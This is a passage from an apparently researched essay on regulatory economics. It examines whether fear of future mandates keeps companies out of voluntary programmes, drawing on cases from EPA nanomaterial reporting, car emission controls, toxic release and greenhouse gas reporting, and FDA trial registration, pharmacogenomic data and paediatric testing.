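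Confidentiality is the best-supported explanation, since officials in Britain and Ireland also mentioned it, and many of the American companies that did report marked information as secret. A start-up whose one valuable asset is a new material has good reason to protect its recipe, however likely it thinks a law is. The identities of the old high-volume chemicals were not secret, which may partly explain why the Challenge did so much better.

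The effect of cost is harder to judge. The basic tier in the United States required only existing information, so it should have been fairly cheap to join. The in-depth tier required companies to pay for tests, and only four volunteered. EPA wrote that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials. A year later, GAO made the broader claim that EPA had concluded most companies were not inclined to supply information at all, but neither version explains why companies were reluctant.

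Some companies probably did not know enough to take part. EPA found confusion among manufacturers over whether carbon nanotubes needed a new-chemical notice, and published a clarification in October 2008. Years later, several companies commenting on the proposed reporting rule said that firms processing materials made by others do not know the particle sizes of those materials. Many companies also had no safety studies to send.

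The schemes offered companies little in return. Hansen and Tickner reviewed a sample of past US voluntary programmes in *The Challenges of Adopting Voluntary Health, Safety and Environment Measures* (2007) and found that participants had responded to technical help, favourable publicity and the threat of regulation. In an interview for Nanowerk's *Implementing successful voluntary nanotechnology environmental programs appears to be a challenge* (2007), Hansen said that the British scheme seemed to lack technical help and publicity. He and Tickner recommended that any voluntary programme for nanomaterials become compulsory within three years. They expected the approaching mandate to motivate companies to join, which contradicts the idea that companies stay out of schemes they expect to become compulsory.

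The evidence for fear of later rules is thinner and mostly second-hand. Irish officials advised other governments to make their surveys look less "regulatory", which suggests they thought that look had put companies off. Denison reported in 2007 that governments at the OECD were discussing ways to raise participation, including limits on how they would use the information they received. Officials probably considered such limits because they suspected that companies feared how governments might use their data. Denison opposed the limits because he thought such concessions would undermine public trust, one of the schemes' original aims.

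The NanoBusiness Commercialization Association and the NanoManufacturing Association each filed more than 30 pages of objections to the mandate proposed in 2015, according to Environmental Defense Fund (2015). In August 2017, DiLoreto, Hilbert and colleagues (2017) wrote to EPA for four industry groups, citing the resources that compliance would take and the lack of instructions. They asked EPA to keep the rule on hold until six months after it had issued final guidance. These objections show that companies expected the rule to be expensive and so had a motive to avoid prompting it, but not that any company had stayed out in 2008 for that reason.

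Participation after the interim report is a rough test of whether a stronger threat of regulation drew companies in. In January 2009 EPA said publicly that it was considering compulsory rules, and the programme stayed open for another year. GAO later counted 31 companies and 132 materials, only slightly more than in December 2008, and some of the seven companies that had promised information apparently never sent it. A warning with no date may have been too weak to change companies' minds. Companies may also have seen no point in volunteering for something that the law would soon require.

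Another fear concerned existing law. EPA wrote that the programme had helped it "identify and follow up with several companies" that owed it new-chemical notices for carbon nanotubes and related materials. It also found 18 reported materials that might count as new chemicals, though some were only at the research stage. A nanotube maker that had missed a notice risked exposing its breach by joining, so it would have had good reason to stay away even if it was sure that EPA would never write another rule.

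### Paying a capped price for old secrets

EPA had dealt with a similar problem in 1991. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act obliges companies to tell EPA promptly when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. Companies and the agency had long disagreed about what the rule covered, and many companies had studies they had never sent in. Submitting one late meant admitting a violation, and the law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day. A study one year overdue could in theory bring a penalty of more than $9 million.

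Under its Compliance Audit Program, EPA offered fixed penalties to companies that signed up to search their own files. They paid $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in people and $6,000 for any other overdue study, up to a cap of $1 million per company. More than 100 companies registered and sent in over 10,000 studies and reports, and EPA collected more than $20 million in penalties. A company with only animal studies to declare reached the cap at its 167th and paid nothing for the rest, so the companies with the most to disclose had a reason to submit everything they found.

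This safe harbour brought in far more hazard information than the nanomaterial programme did. The companies already had the studies, and the offer changed little about the cost of finding them or the wish for secrecy, so the penalty had probably been much of what held them back. But the offer also had a deadline, and a company that ignored the offer could expect worse treatment if EPA found its studies later. EPA was enforcing an existing duty, so the programme was voluntary only in a limited sense.

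EPA could make a firm offer in 1991 because it controlled the penalties and could state the maximum a company would pay. It would have had much more trouble reassuring a nanomaterial company in 2008 about the cost of a rule it had not yet written.

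## Emissions: car exhaust controls, toxic releases and greenhouse gas reporting

American carmakers in the early 1960s had a clearer idea of what regulation to expect than the nanomaterial companies that stayed out of EPA's programme in 2008, which could only guess whether a rule would follow. California law set out what would happen once somebody produced a device that cleaned car exhaust.

Around 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out that Los Angeles smog forms when sunlight acts on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, much of which came from cars. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wrote to the carmakers to ask what they were doing about smog. Ford replied that exhaust gases dispersed quickly and posed no pollution problem. That December the industry's trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, set up a joint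 research committee, and in 1955 the companies agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free.

California's 1960 law created a board to test exhaust control devices, and required such devices on new cars roughly a year after the board had certified two that worked. Nobody had to submit a device, but a carmaker that submitted a good one would help trigger a mandate for every new car it sold in the state. In the joining inequality, the chance of a mandate was much higher if a company came forward (p1) than if none did (p0).

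Parts makers had the opposite incentive, since a mandate would create their market. In June 1964 the board certified four devices, all from outside the car industry, which made exhaust controls compulsory from the 1966 models. The carmakers had said in March that they would be ready for the 1967 models, but in August they announced that they could fit controls of their own design a year earlier, and the parts makers lost most of the business they had expected.

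### The Justice Department's case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the trade association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under antitrust law. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to remove competition in developing and fitting pollution controls. It said they had agreed to fit new devices only on dates that suited all of them, and had also used the patent agreement to remove competition.

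The department alleged that the companies had agreed to three delays. In 1961 they allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 models to fit cars sold outside California with a valve that recycles fumes from the engine's crankcase, though they could have done so a year earlier and some were willing to. In 1962 and 1963 they allegedly agreed to put off an improvement to the valve. In early 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that exhaust controls would have to wait for the 1967 models, though every company could have fitted them to the 1966 models.

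The companies denied the charges and settled. The consent decree of 1969, a court order agreed by both sides, required them to end the alleged agreements, license their existing pollution patents royalty-free to anyone, and stop exchanging confidential research on emission controls. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. The decree contained no admission of guilt, and no court ruled on the evidence because there was no trial. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, and several members of Congress had pressed for an open trial to avoid this outcome. A Justice Department memorandum that reached the Congressional Record in 1971 gives more detail, but it is the prosecutors' account.

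The 1964 reversal is the best public evidence of deliberate delay. Five months after saying that 1966 was too soon for exhaust controls, the companies said they could meet that date. They may have had the technology all along, as the department alleged, or they may have hurried once the alternative was to fit their cars with devices bought from outsiders.

Even if the companies did agree to delay, fear of stricter rules is only one possible reason. Carmakers had little prospect of persuading drivers to buy the device, because a driver who paid extra for a clean exhaust would breathe the same air as everyone else. Each company also had reason to worry that a rival would advertise cleaner cars first. The government did not have to establish why the companies delayed, because an agreement to hold back a product could break antitrust law whatever the motive.

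The carmakers did volunteer when the step was cheap, fitting the crankcase valve to cars sold in California from the 1961 models. Abraham Ribicoff, the federal health secretary, then warned that he would ask Congress for a law unless they fitted it nationwide, which they did from 1963. Any fear they had that Californian rules would spread was justified. Congress passed a national law in 1965, and federal exhaust standards much like California's applied from the 1968 models.

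### Two models of withheld innovation

Yao (1988), in *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control*, models the regulation of carmakers as a two-period game. The regulator does not know how good the industry is at developing cleaner engines. It sets a standard, observes how the industry performs, and then sets another. An industry that spends heavily on research and does well shows that it could meet a tighter standard, so it has a reason to spend less. Unlike Soviet managers, who held back output, Yao's carmakers hold back the research itself, so the regulator cannot find the missing technology by inspecting what the companies already have.

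Yao treats the industry as a single player. In Puller's model firms compete, and one may innovate to bring about a standard that costs its rivals more. For example, suppose two carmakers each earn $100 million a year, and a regulator will require a device on all cars as soon as either company shows that it works. If both can make the device equally cheaply, the mandate leaves each with $90 million, so neither will show that it works. But if one holds the patent and can charge the other for using it, the patent holder might earn $105 million while its rival earns $75 million, so it would show the regulator that the device works.

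The two companies together earn $200 million if nobody comes forward and $180 million if somebody does. They can protect the larger sum by agreeing in advance to share patents for free, because the inventor would then earn $90 million, the same as its rival. A royalty-free patent agreement like the carmakers' would have had this effect whatever the companies intended. But it could not bind outside firms, which supplied the four devices of 1964.

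Yao and Puller show that a profit-seeking company in that position could rationally hold back, which makes the fear of later standards plausible, but their models are not evidence of what the carmakers thought. Carmakers that simply wanted to avoid the expense would have delayed in the same way. To separate the two motives, a historian would need company papers in which somebody argued against finishing or showing a device because regulators would then demand it, or something better.

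### The 33/50 Program

In February 1991, EPA began a voluntary programme to reduce factory pollution. It asked companies to help cut the national total of releases and waste transfers of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, both from 1988 levels. Companies joined by writing to EPA and could set any target they liked.

EPA first invited the roughly 550 companies with the largest releases, and later several thousand more. Nearly 1,300 of the roughly 8,000 invited companies joined, or about one in six. More than half of the largest polluters accepted. National releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals had fallen by half by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

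Companies already knew when they received the letter that rules were coming. In November 1990 Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to list 189 hazardous air pollutants, including all 17 of the programme's chemicals, and given EPA ten years to write emission standards for the industries that released them. Joining the programme could not prevent those standards, but it could give a company a head start on meeting them and possibly some goodwill at EPA.

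Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, found that the companies most likely to join were large and had high toxic releases. Companies in industries that advertise heavily to consumers were also more likely to join, which suggests that they valued the public recognition. These results fit badly with the idea that the firms with the most to reveal stay away, but joining revealed little new because the Toxics Release Inventory had already published every large plant's releases.

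Khanna and Damon (1999) tested the effect of the expected air rules more directly in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*. They studied 123 chemical firms from 1991 to 1993 and used each firm's releases of the listed air pollutants to measure how much the coming standards would cost it. Firms with higher expected costs were more likely to join. Khanna and Damon also estimated that joining cut releases of the 17 chemicals by about 28 per cent, lowered firms' current return on investment and raised the long-run profits that investors expected.

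This is some of the clearest evidence that an expected law can draw companies into a voluntary scheme, but in this case Congress had already passed the law. Joining could not make the air rules more likely, and companies could not join in exchange for avoiding legislation, as they can in Segerson and Miceli's model.

A company could still have worried about what the rules would require. For most industries, EPA had to make the limit for existing plants at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 per cent already achieved. In a category of 50 plants, the limit could be no looser than the average of the best six. A plant that made deep voluntary cuts could enter that group and tighten the limit for the other 44. It would already be close to the limit, so most of the extra cost would fall on its competitors.

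Congress had softened this effect in two ways. EPA had to leave out plants that had only recently reached the very lowest emission rates. A plant that cut its hazardous emissions by 90 per cent before EPA proposed the standard for its category could also get six more years to comply. Companies could count on this extension because it was in the statute.

Later researchers doubted that the programme caused the reductions. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded that members' releases had been falling before 1991 and largely continued on the same trend. Because the baseline was 1988, members could count cuts they had made before the programme existed.

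In *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer and companies had to phase them out anyway. She then found that membership had not reduced emissions in several important industries, including the chemical industry, where Khanna and Damon had found a large reduction. Innes and Sam, however, found that joining lowered pollution, and that members had fewer inspections afterwards despite EPA's promise of neutral enforcement.

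If Vidovic and Khanna are right, many companies joined because they had already done the work. Joining took little more than a letter, so a small reward would have been enough to attract them. The air rules could also have caused the cuts, with or without the programme. Khanna and Damon's finding about who joined still holds despite these objections, but it is weaker evidence about whether an expected law persuades companies to do more than they had planned.

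### Reporting greenhouse gases by choice

Section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 set up a public register in which companies could voluntarily record their greenhouse gas emissions and reductions. The Department of Energy issued guidelines in 1994, and 108 organisations reported in the first year. A little over 200 reported in most later years, many of them electricity companies.

Under the guidelines, a company could report on its whole business or on one project, and could measure a reduction either from its past emissions or from an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. A utility whose emissions had grown by 5 million tons could therefore report a reduction of 1 million tons from improvements at one power station and leave out the rest.

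*Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared what electricity companies reported with what they emitted. As a group, participants in the voluntary reporting scheme reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions from companies that did not take part fell over the same period. The paper found no effect of participation on the carbon that companies emitted per unit of electricity.

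Participants could use their reports to the register to demonstrate reductions, and many hoped that a future climate law would give them credit for these. After the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which wealthy countries agreed to limit their emissions, an American law seemed possible. Nobody knew which year's emissions it would measure reductions from, so early reductions might not count.

### How a baseline can punish early action

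Suppose two power companies each emitted 100 tons in 1995. One cuts to 80 tons by 2000 and the other does nothing. In 2005, a law requires every company to emit 20 per cent less than it did in a baseline year.

| Baseline year | Limit for the early mover | Further cut it must make | Limit for the company that waited | Further cut it must make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 2000 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20 |

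With the 2000 baseline, the early mover has to cut 36 tons in total and its competitor only 20. The extra tons will probably cost more, because companies tend to make the cheap cuts first. If the first 20 tons cost $5 each and the next 16 cost $15 each, the early mover spends $340 and its competitor $100. In the joining inequality, the early mover has raised its own cost of the mandate (M1) by $240, which is another form of the Soviet factory's problem.

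A trading system can have the same flaw. If the government gives out free emission permits in proportion to emissions in 2000, a company that waited to cut its emissions gets more permits and can sell those it does not need. Congress avoided this in the 1990 programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. It based most first-phase allowances on the fuel each plant burned from 1985 to 1987, multiplied by a common emission rate, so a plant did not lose allowances for having been clean.

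An early baseline protects companies that act later, but they have to trust it before they act. In 1998 Senators John Chafee, Connie Mack and Joseph Lieberman proposed a bill that would have let the government promise credits for early reductions, to be used if the country later limited emissions. It did not pass. Opponents such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the credits would be worthless without a limit on emissions, so companies that held them would lobby for one. They feared that a protection meant to encourage voluntary action would lead to a mandate.

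Credits have another drawback. If the total limit is fixed, each ton credited to an early mover tightens the limit for others. If it is not, credits for dubious reductions let total emissions rise. Kim and Lyon's results suggest that many reductions on the register would have been dubious.

President George W. Bush took up the companies' complaint in February 2002. He asked for reforms so that a future climate policy would not penalise companies for registering reductions, and for credits that companies could transfer. The revised guidelines of 2006 tightened the reporting rules but left out the transferable credits. In any case, no president could have guaranteed how a later Congress would treat the baseline.

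The baseline problem discourages early cuts but not reporting. A company that has already cut its emissions has more reason to put the cuts on record, in case a later law counts them. The prospect of regulation therefore probably led some companies to join the register, although they had little reason to report their emissions in full. It is much harder to know how many companies delayed cuts to keep a high baseline, because they would have been unlikely to announce it.

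### Compulsory reporting and the attempt to end it

Congress left the voluntary register running and funded a separate EPA programme in its spending act for fiscal year 2008. EPA finished the resulting rule in October 2009. It required large emitters and suppliers of fuels and industrial gases to report every year, starting with their 2010 emissions. The Department of Energy's statistical agency suspended the voluntary register in 2011, citing budget cuts. About 8,200 large emitters now have to report, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026), compared with the 200 or so organisations that used to volunteer.

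Greenhouse gas reporting is fairly cheap for most companies. An EPA (2025) staff briefing put the cost at $41 million a year for about 5,700 reporters outside oil and gas, or roughly $7,200 each. Oil and gas companies face more complicated rules, which EPA tightened in 2024 to cover sources such as very large leaks. One consultant predicted that the new method would raise some companies' reported methane emissions four to ten times. The reports also help determine a charge on excess methane, so companies have a direct financial reason to care what they report.

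The programme looked like a ratchet until the government tried to reverse it. A compulsory scheme had followed a voluntary one, EPA had widened it, and Congress had based a charge on the data. In September 2025 EPA proposed a rule, *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), to end reporting by most industries and by companies that distribute natural gas. The rest of the oil and gas industry would stop reporting until it had to report its emissions for 2034, the year to which Congress had already postponed the methane charge.

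EPA had not finalised the repeal by mid-October 2026. It first moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026, and environmental groups challenged that delay in court in April (Bloomberg Government, *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay*, 2026). In October EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, and said it was still reassessing the programme. Companies are therefore still legally required to report, but none has yet had to file a federal report on its 2025 emissions.

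Many of the companies that have to report asked EPA to keep the programme. ExxonMobil, Shell, the US Chamber of Commerce and the main oil and gas trade associations did so, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtained EPA records under freedom of information law. The American Gas Association wrote that its members relied on the data to show investors and customers that they had cut methane. *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (July 2026), a survey by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, added that companies also use federal data to meet foreign governments' requirements.

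In Ruhl and Salzman's account, the few who gain from a rule defend it, and here regulated companies were among the programme's defenders, though many of them wanted the methane section weakened. The American Petroleum Institute's president, Mike Sommers, said that companies preferred stricter regulation to a decade or more of uncertainty. A few opposed the mandatory programme. Continental Resources, an oil company, wanted it abolished, and the Ohio Oil and Gas Association suggested making it voluntary.

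State rules have also made the federal reporting duty harder to undo. Beveridge & Diamond count at least nine state reporting programmes that draw on the federal rule. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities could lapse if the federal rule is repealed, because the state refers to the federal methods without fixing a version. California, Colorado, Oregon and Washington refer to the methods as they stood on a set date or have otherwise protected their programmes. New York adopted its own compulsory programme in December 2025, partly in anticipation of the federal repeal, and expects its first reports in June 2027. It measures warming over 20 years, whereas the federal programme uses 100, and so gives more weight to methane. A company that no longer had to report federally could still have to report to several states.

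Repeal could also be hard to reverse. EPA based its proposal partly on a narrow reading of its power to collect greenhouse gas data. Jenks and Dewey (2025), in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, warn that this reading would constrain the agency's authority if courts accepted it. A later administration might then need a new law from Congress to restore the reports. In February 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis for its climate rules. In October it proposed to loosen methane limits while keeping its authority to set them, according to Santarsiero (2026), in *President Trump Unveils EPA's New Contradictory Methane Proposal at Campaign Rally*.

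Obligations can therefore loosen, and a company is mistaken if it refuses a voluntary scheme because it believes they never do. But it took a change of president to start the repeal, and the duty was still law more than a year after the repeal was proposed. A company deciding whether to volunteer would be sensible to treat a later mandate as long-lasting, though not permanent.

In 2017 the American Petroleum Institute started the Environmental Partnership, through which companies voluntarily reduce methane leaks. An internal email about its first meeting, among the records that the National Security Archive obtained or cites, also gives unusually direct evidence of motive. David van Hoogstraten, a BP executive, wrote that the hope was "to stave off future regulation". He doubted that the programme would do so alone, but expected it to help the industry shape any rule that came. He explained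 that a company starts with voluntary steps, and then "that (and not much more) becomes the regulation".

Van Hoogstraten expected the scheme to harden and saw this as a reason to join. In terms of the joining inequality, he thought volunteering would lower both the chance of a mandate and its cost, because the industry would have written the first draft of the rules. He was writing to colleagues and had no need to impress a regulator, but this is one executive's view of one programme. The industry had also designed this scheme itself, and companies may feel differently about one in which government officials decide what to ask for.

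Under the Super Emitter Program of 2024, EPA certifies outside groups to spot very large methane leaks, for instance by satellite. The American Exploration & Production Council, which represents independent drillers, told EPA in May 2024 that the programme served an important function but would be better if its reports did not "trigger mandatory actions" such as repairs. This was close to asking for a limit on how the reports could be used. A year later, under a friendlier administration, the council recommended dropping the programme from all requirements. If EPA kept it, the council wanted it to resemble Natural Gas STAR, a voluntary EPA scheme that, according to the National Security Archive, has had extremely low participation.

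## Medicines: trial registration, genomic data and tests in children

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A company that volunteers data to FDA is therefore giving them to the agency that decides what it may sell and to which patients. The oil drillers who objected to methane reports that could trigger mandatory action were mostly worried about repairs, whereas a drug company that volunteers an unfavorable finding could lose part of the market for its best-selling product.

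### The register and the journal editors

If a company runs five trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well, doctors will think too highly of the drug. A public register that lists trials when they begin lets outsiders notice the missing three. In November 1997 Congress required companies and other sponsors to register trials that tested whether a treatment worked for a serious or life-threatening condition. The requirement covered only trials under an investigational new drug application, which a company must file before it tests an unapproved drug in people. The National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to hold these registrations, and sponsors could list any other trial there voluntarily.

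Congress set no specific penalty for failing to register, and many companies did the minimum. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) described industry's compliance with the 1997 registration requirement as "improving but imperfect". Sponsors had to name the treatment, but the law did not specify how informative the name had to be. By May 2005, Merck had entered a vague term such as "investigational drug" in 120 of its 132 records of drug trials, and GlaxoSmithKline had done so in 53 of 104.

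In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading medical journals, announced that their journals would publish only registered trials. Sponsors had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. A company could still lawfully leave a trial unregistered if the 1997 law did not cover it, but it would then have trouble publishing the results in journals that doctors read.

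Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked at the library that ran the registry, compared its contents in May 2005 and four weeks after the deadline. The total rose by 73 per cent, from 13,153 trials to 22,714, with a spike in registrations in the weeks around 13 September. Company trials that were not under an investigational application rose from 77 to 1,348. Those under such an application rose from 2,010 to 3,516, though some of that increase may have been late compliance with the old duty. The number of companies with registered trials grew from 328 to 575.

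### Editors, lawsuits or an expected law

In 2005, companies had good reason to expect a stricter law. Senators introduced the Fair Access to Clinical Trials Act in February, and House members introduced their own version in June. But bills that had been pending for months do not explain a spike in registrations around one date in September. They also do not explain why the number of treatment trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 in May to 4,825 in October. More than half of the added trials took place outside the United States, where an American law would have had little reach.

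Lawsuits were a second source of pressure. In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued GlaxoSmithKline for allegedly concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. The company settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trial results online. The case probably made it harder for companies to oppose registration in public, but it did not make GlaxoSmithKline's own register entries much clearer. The settlement covered results rather than registration, and nine months later about half of the company's entries still failed to identify the drug.

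The editors had more effect on the entries. In 2005 their committee warned that it would treat a registration as inadequate if fields were missing or contained "uninformative terminology" (ICMJE 2005). Between May and October, Merck corrected 119 of its 120 vague records. GlaxoSmithKline left 47 of its 53 vague records unchanged, although almost all its new records were specific.

Companies also differed in whether they filled in an optional field for the primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether a treatment works. A company that does not commit to one in advance can later report whichever measurement looks best. Pfizer filled in the field for 221 of the 224 trials it registered that summer, and Novartis for 8 of 239. Both companies faced the same journals, bills in Congress and risk of lawsuits. Zarin and colleagues suggest that companies were not equally comfortable with disclosure,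 and report that some complained that naming a drug and its outcome measure early could reveal commercial secrets. That complaint is about competitors, and companies would have had it even if they had expected no further law.

So the journals' deadline is the best explanation for the jump in registrations, though the lawsuits and bills may have played a smaller part. In terms of the joining inequality, the editors raised the benefit of registering (b) and barely changed the chance of a law. One company's decision to register would hardly have affected whether Congress acted.

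The editors could refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but they could not make a company publish a bad result, and the company might not want to. Congress addressed this in September 2007 by requiring sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage, and to post results for approved products, generally within a year of completing the trial. Sponsors that broke the law risked penalties of up to $10,000 a day. A federal rule of 2016 extended the duty to post results to products that FDA had not approved. FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

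*Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) reports that the registry held 36,249 trials by May 2007, before the new law. That implies at least 160 new trials a week since October 2005. By September 2010 sponsors were registering about 330 a week, according to *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011). The law probably accounts for part of the increase, though the World Medical Association also made registration an ethical requirement in 2008.

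Trial registration did become a legal requirement, but the companies that volunteered in 2005 do not seem to have caused this. The 2007 article attributes public concern to "high-profile disclosures" of hidden trial data. Congress was reacting to what companies had concealed, much as EPA regulated nanomaterials after most companies had failed to report them.

### Genomic data and a promise not to use them

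Pharmacogenomics, the study of how patients' genes affect their response to drugs, can show that a drug works well only in some patients or is dangerous to others. Around 2000 most large companies saw this as a threat, according to *A Milestone Moment For Pharmacogenomics*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, because they expected FDA to use genetic findings to narrow their drugs' approved uses. If a drug sells $1 billion a year and a company's voluntary study has a 1 per cent chance of leading FDA to exclude a quarter of the patients, the expected loss is $2.5 million in sales a year. That could easily exceed the value of some scientific advice from the agency.

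FDA had heard that companies were reluctant even to begin such testing during the stages of development it regulated, because they did not know how the agency would use the results. Like the carmakers in Yao's model, they had a reason to hold back the research itself. Slides by Goodsaid and Frueh, two officials in FDA's genomics group, date the idea of a "safe harbor" to May 2002. FDA published a draft policy in November 2003 and the final version, *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions*, in March 2005.

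Under the policy, a company with a drug in trials had to submit genetic results if it used them to choose patients or doses for a trial, or to argue that the drug was safe or effective. It also had to submit results from well-established tests, such as those for gene variants that change how fast the body breaks down certain drugs. Companies could choose whether to submit exploratory research, such as measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in patients' blood that they could not yet interpret.

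A company could volunteer such data by sending FDA a journal article with the underlying measurements, or a full report of the experiment. FDA estimated that this took about 50 hours. The package, with a special cover sheet, went to the Interdisciplinary Pharmacogenomic Review Group, a team drawn from several parts of the agency. The group analysed the data and offered the company an informal meeting. FDA promised not to use these data when deciding on a drug application. FDA (2005) also described a procedure to stop the review of voluntary data from compromising its other reviews.

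### Gaps in the promise

FDA's promise only partly limited how it could use the data companies volunteered. It made the promise in a guidance document that, by its own terms, did not bind the agency, whereas Congress has written some limits on the use of shared cybersecurity data into statute. If later evidence made a company's voluntary data relevant to safety or effectiveness, the company had to submit the data again as part of its application. The officials who decided on drugs could also consult the review group, so a scientist who had read a company's exploratory data might later advise on its product.

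The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), which represented more than 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies, had raised both problems in its comments on the 2003 draft. It wanted FDA to spell out how the group could reclassify voluntary data as necessary for a decision, and what a company could do about it. It also argued that no group member should be directly involved in regulatory decisions. Its other concerns were unrelated to approvals. BIO asked who would own the invention if FDA scientists discovered a new use for a genetic marker while reading several companies' data. Many companies also worried that competitors could obtain their data through freedom of information requests.

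FDA listed a contribution to "data-based policies and guidances" among the benefits of taking part, and gave the review group the job of helping to develop policy. It never promised to keep the data out of its future rules. *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* (Xu, Thakkar and colleagues, 2016), a paper by FDA scientists, reports that the submissions were important in shaping policy on how companies should submit such data and how FDA should review them. The agency repeated companies' analyses and found that even slight changes in statistical method could produce substantially different results, which it needed to know before it set standards.

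A company that joined was therefore protected from a harmful decision on its own drug but exposed to a stricter rule for the whole industry. That makes the programme a useful but imperfect test of which fear matters more.

### How many companies took part

Take-up was modest. FDA's *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions; Draft Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2023) reports that the agency had received over 50 submissions in 20 years by March 2023. Most of them came in the early years. Pink Sheet's *Comfort Level Rising With Voluntary Genomic Data Submission* reports that FDA had an annual target of 20 and at one point expected to reach it for the first time. Xconomy's *The Genomics Comeback* (2010) reports that FDA and companies had held 45 face-to-face meetings about voluntary data by June 2010. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget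 Review* (2017) reports three submissions in 2013 and none since.

These numbers are hard to turn into a participation rate because no one knows how many companies had suitable data. A survey by Pettit, des Etages and colleagues (2010), reported in *Current and Future Applications of Toxicogenomics*, gives a rough idea. They invited about 300 specialists who use gene activity to study whether drugs and chemicals are toxic, and 112 replied. Of those in regulated industries, 17 per cent had submitted voluntary data to a regulator, and nearly half said they would consider it in future. The survey covered laboratory and animal research and drew on the mailing lists of a group that promoted the field, so it probably overstates interest among companies in general.

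Almost 80 per cent of respondents named patents and intellectual property as a potential barrier to sharing, as BIO had, and nearly half mentioned differences in data format. Some worried that lawyers could use a later analysis of old data against them. Respondents did not see regulators as the main obstacle. More than half saw value in giving regulators data voluntarily, but only about a third saw value in mandatory submission.

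Some evidence suggests that the promise helped. Three years into the programme, Frueh said that companies had become more comfortable with FDA's ability to keep voluntary data apart from its regulatory decisions. The wording of the promise had not changed, so any new trust must have come from seeing FDA keep it. However, Frueh was one of the officials running the programme, and genetic testing was becoming more common at the same time. Companies also benefited from sharing data because they could find out how FDA would interpret a new kind of evidence before they had to rely on it. Goodsaid told Xconomy that FDA had learned the most from the exchange.

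Companies volunteered even though FDA had told them that the data would inform its policies, so fear of a future industry-wide rule was evidently not decisive for them. But FDA received only two or three submissions in an average year. Its promise would presumably have attracted more if it had dealt with all of companies' fears, and it left companies unsure about patents and freedom of information requests.

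The later fall in submissions is poor evidence of a ratchet, because FDA had opened other channels for discussing genetic markers. The industry's view of the science had also changed. Companies that had once feared genetic tests would shrink a drug's approved market came to see them as a way to find the patients the drug would help most.

### The 2023 proposal to require more

In March 2023 FDA said it planned to end the voluntary programme and published a draft policy to replace the 2005 one. *Pharmacogenomic data guidance* (Schneider, 2023) reports that Pfizer and an industry working group told the agency the draft would make many voluntary exploratory submissions compulsory. The working group warned that companies would have less incentive to run exploratory genetic studies on their trial data. It asked FDA to keep the voluntary system, or at least not to apply new requirements to studies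 already done.

If FDA adopts the draft as companies read it, the voluntary scheme will have become mandatory after about twenty years, helped partly by what FDA learned from the volunteers. FDA's website lists the 2005 policy as final. The working group had an obvious interest in predicting harm, but its argument is sound if companies must report only the studies they choose to run, because they can avoid reporting by not running them. They could not do this if FDA required them to run the studies. The lobbying arm of the American Cancer Society asked FDA which of these duties it meant.

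### Six more months without competition

The FDA and Congress faced the same choice with children's medicines. Of the drugs that doctors prescribed for children, companies had historically tested only about 20 per cent in children, according to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*. Doctors had to guess the right dose from results in adults. Children make up a small market for most drugs, and trials in children are difficult, so companies had little to gain from running them.

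The 1997 law that created the duty to register trials also offered companies a reward for testing in children. FDA would send a company a written request for specific studies. If the company completed them, it received six more months of market exclusivity, during which FDA would not approve cheaper generic copies. The company earned the extension even if the studies showed that the drug did not work in children, so it had no reason to fear that a bad result would lose it the reward.

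The reward was worth most for best-selling drugs. If a drug sells $1 billion a year and generic copies would take 80 per cent of those sales, a six-month extension protects about $400 million in sales, while the studies cost perhaps $20 million. For a drug that sells $20 million a year, the extension protects only $8 million, so the company would lose money by volunteering. A company whose drug already has generic competitors gains nothing.

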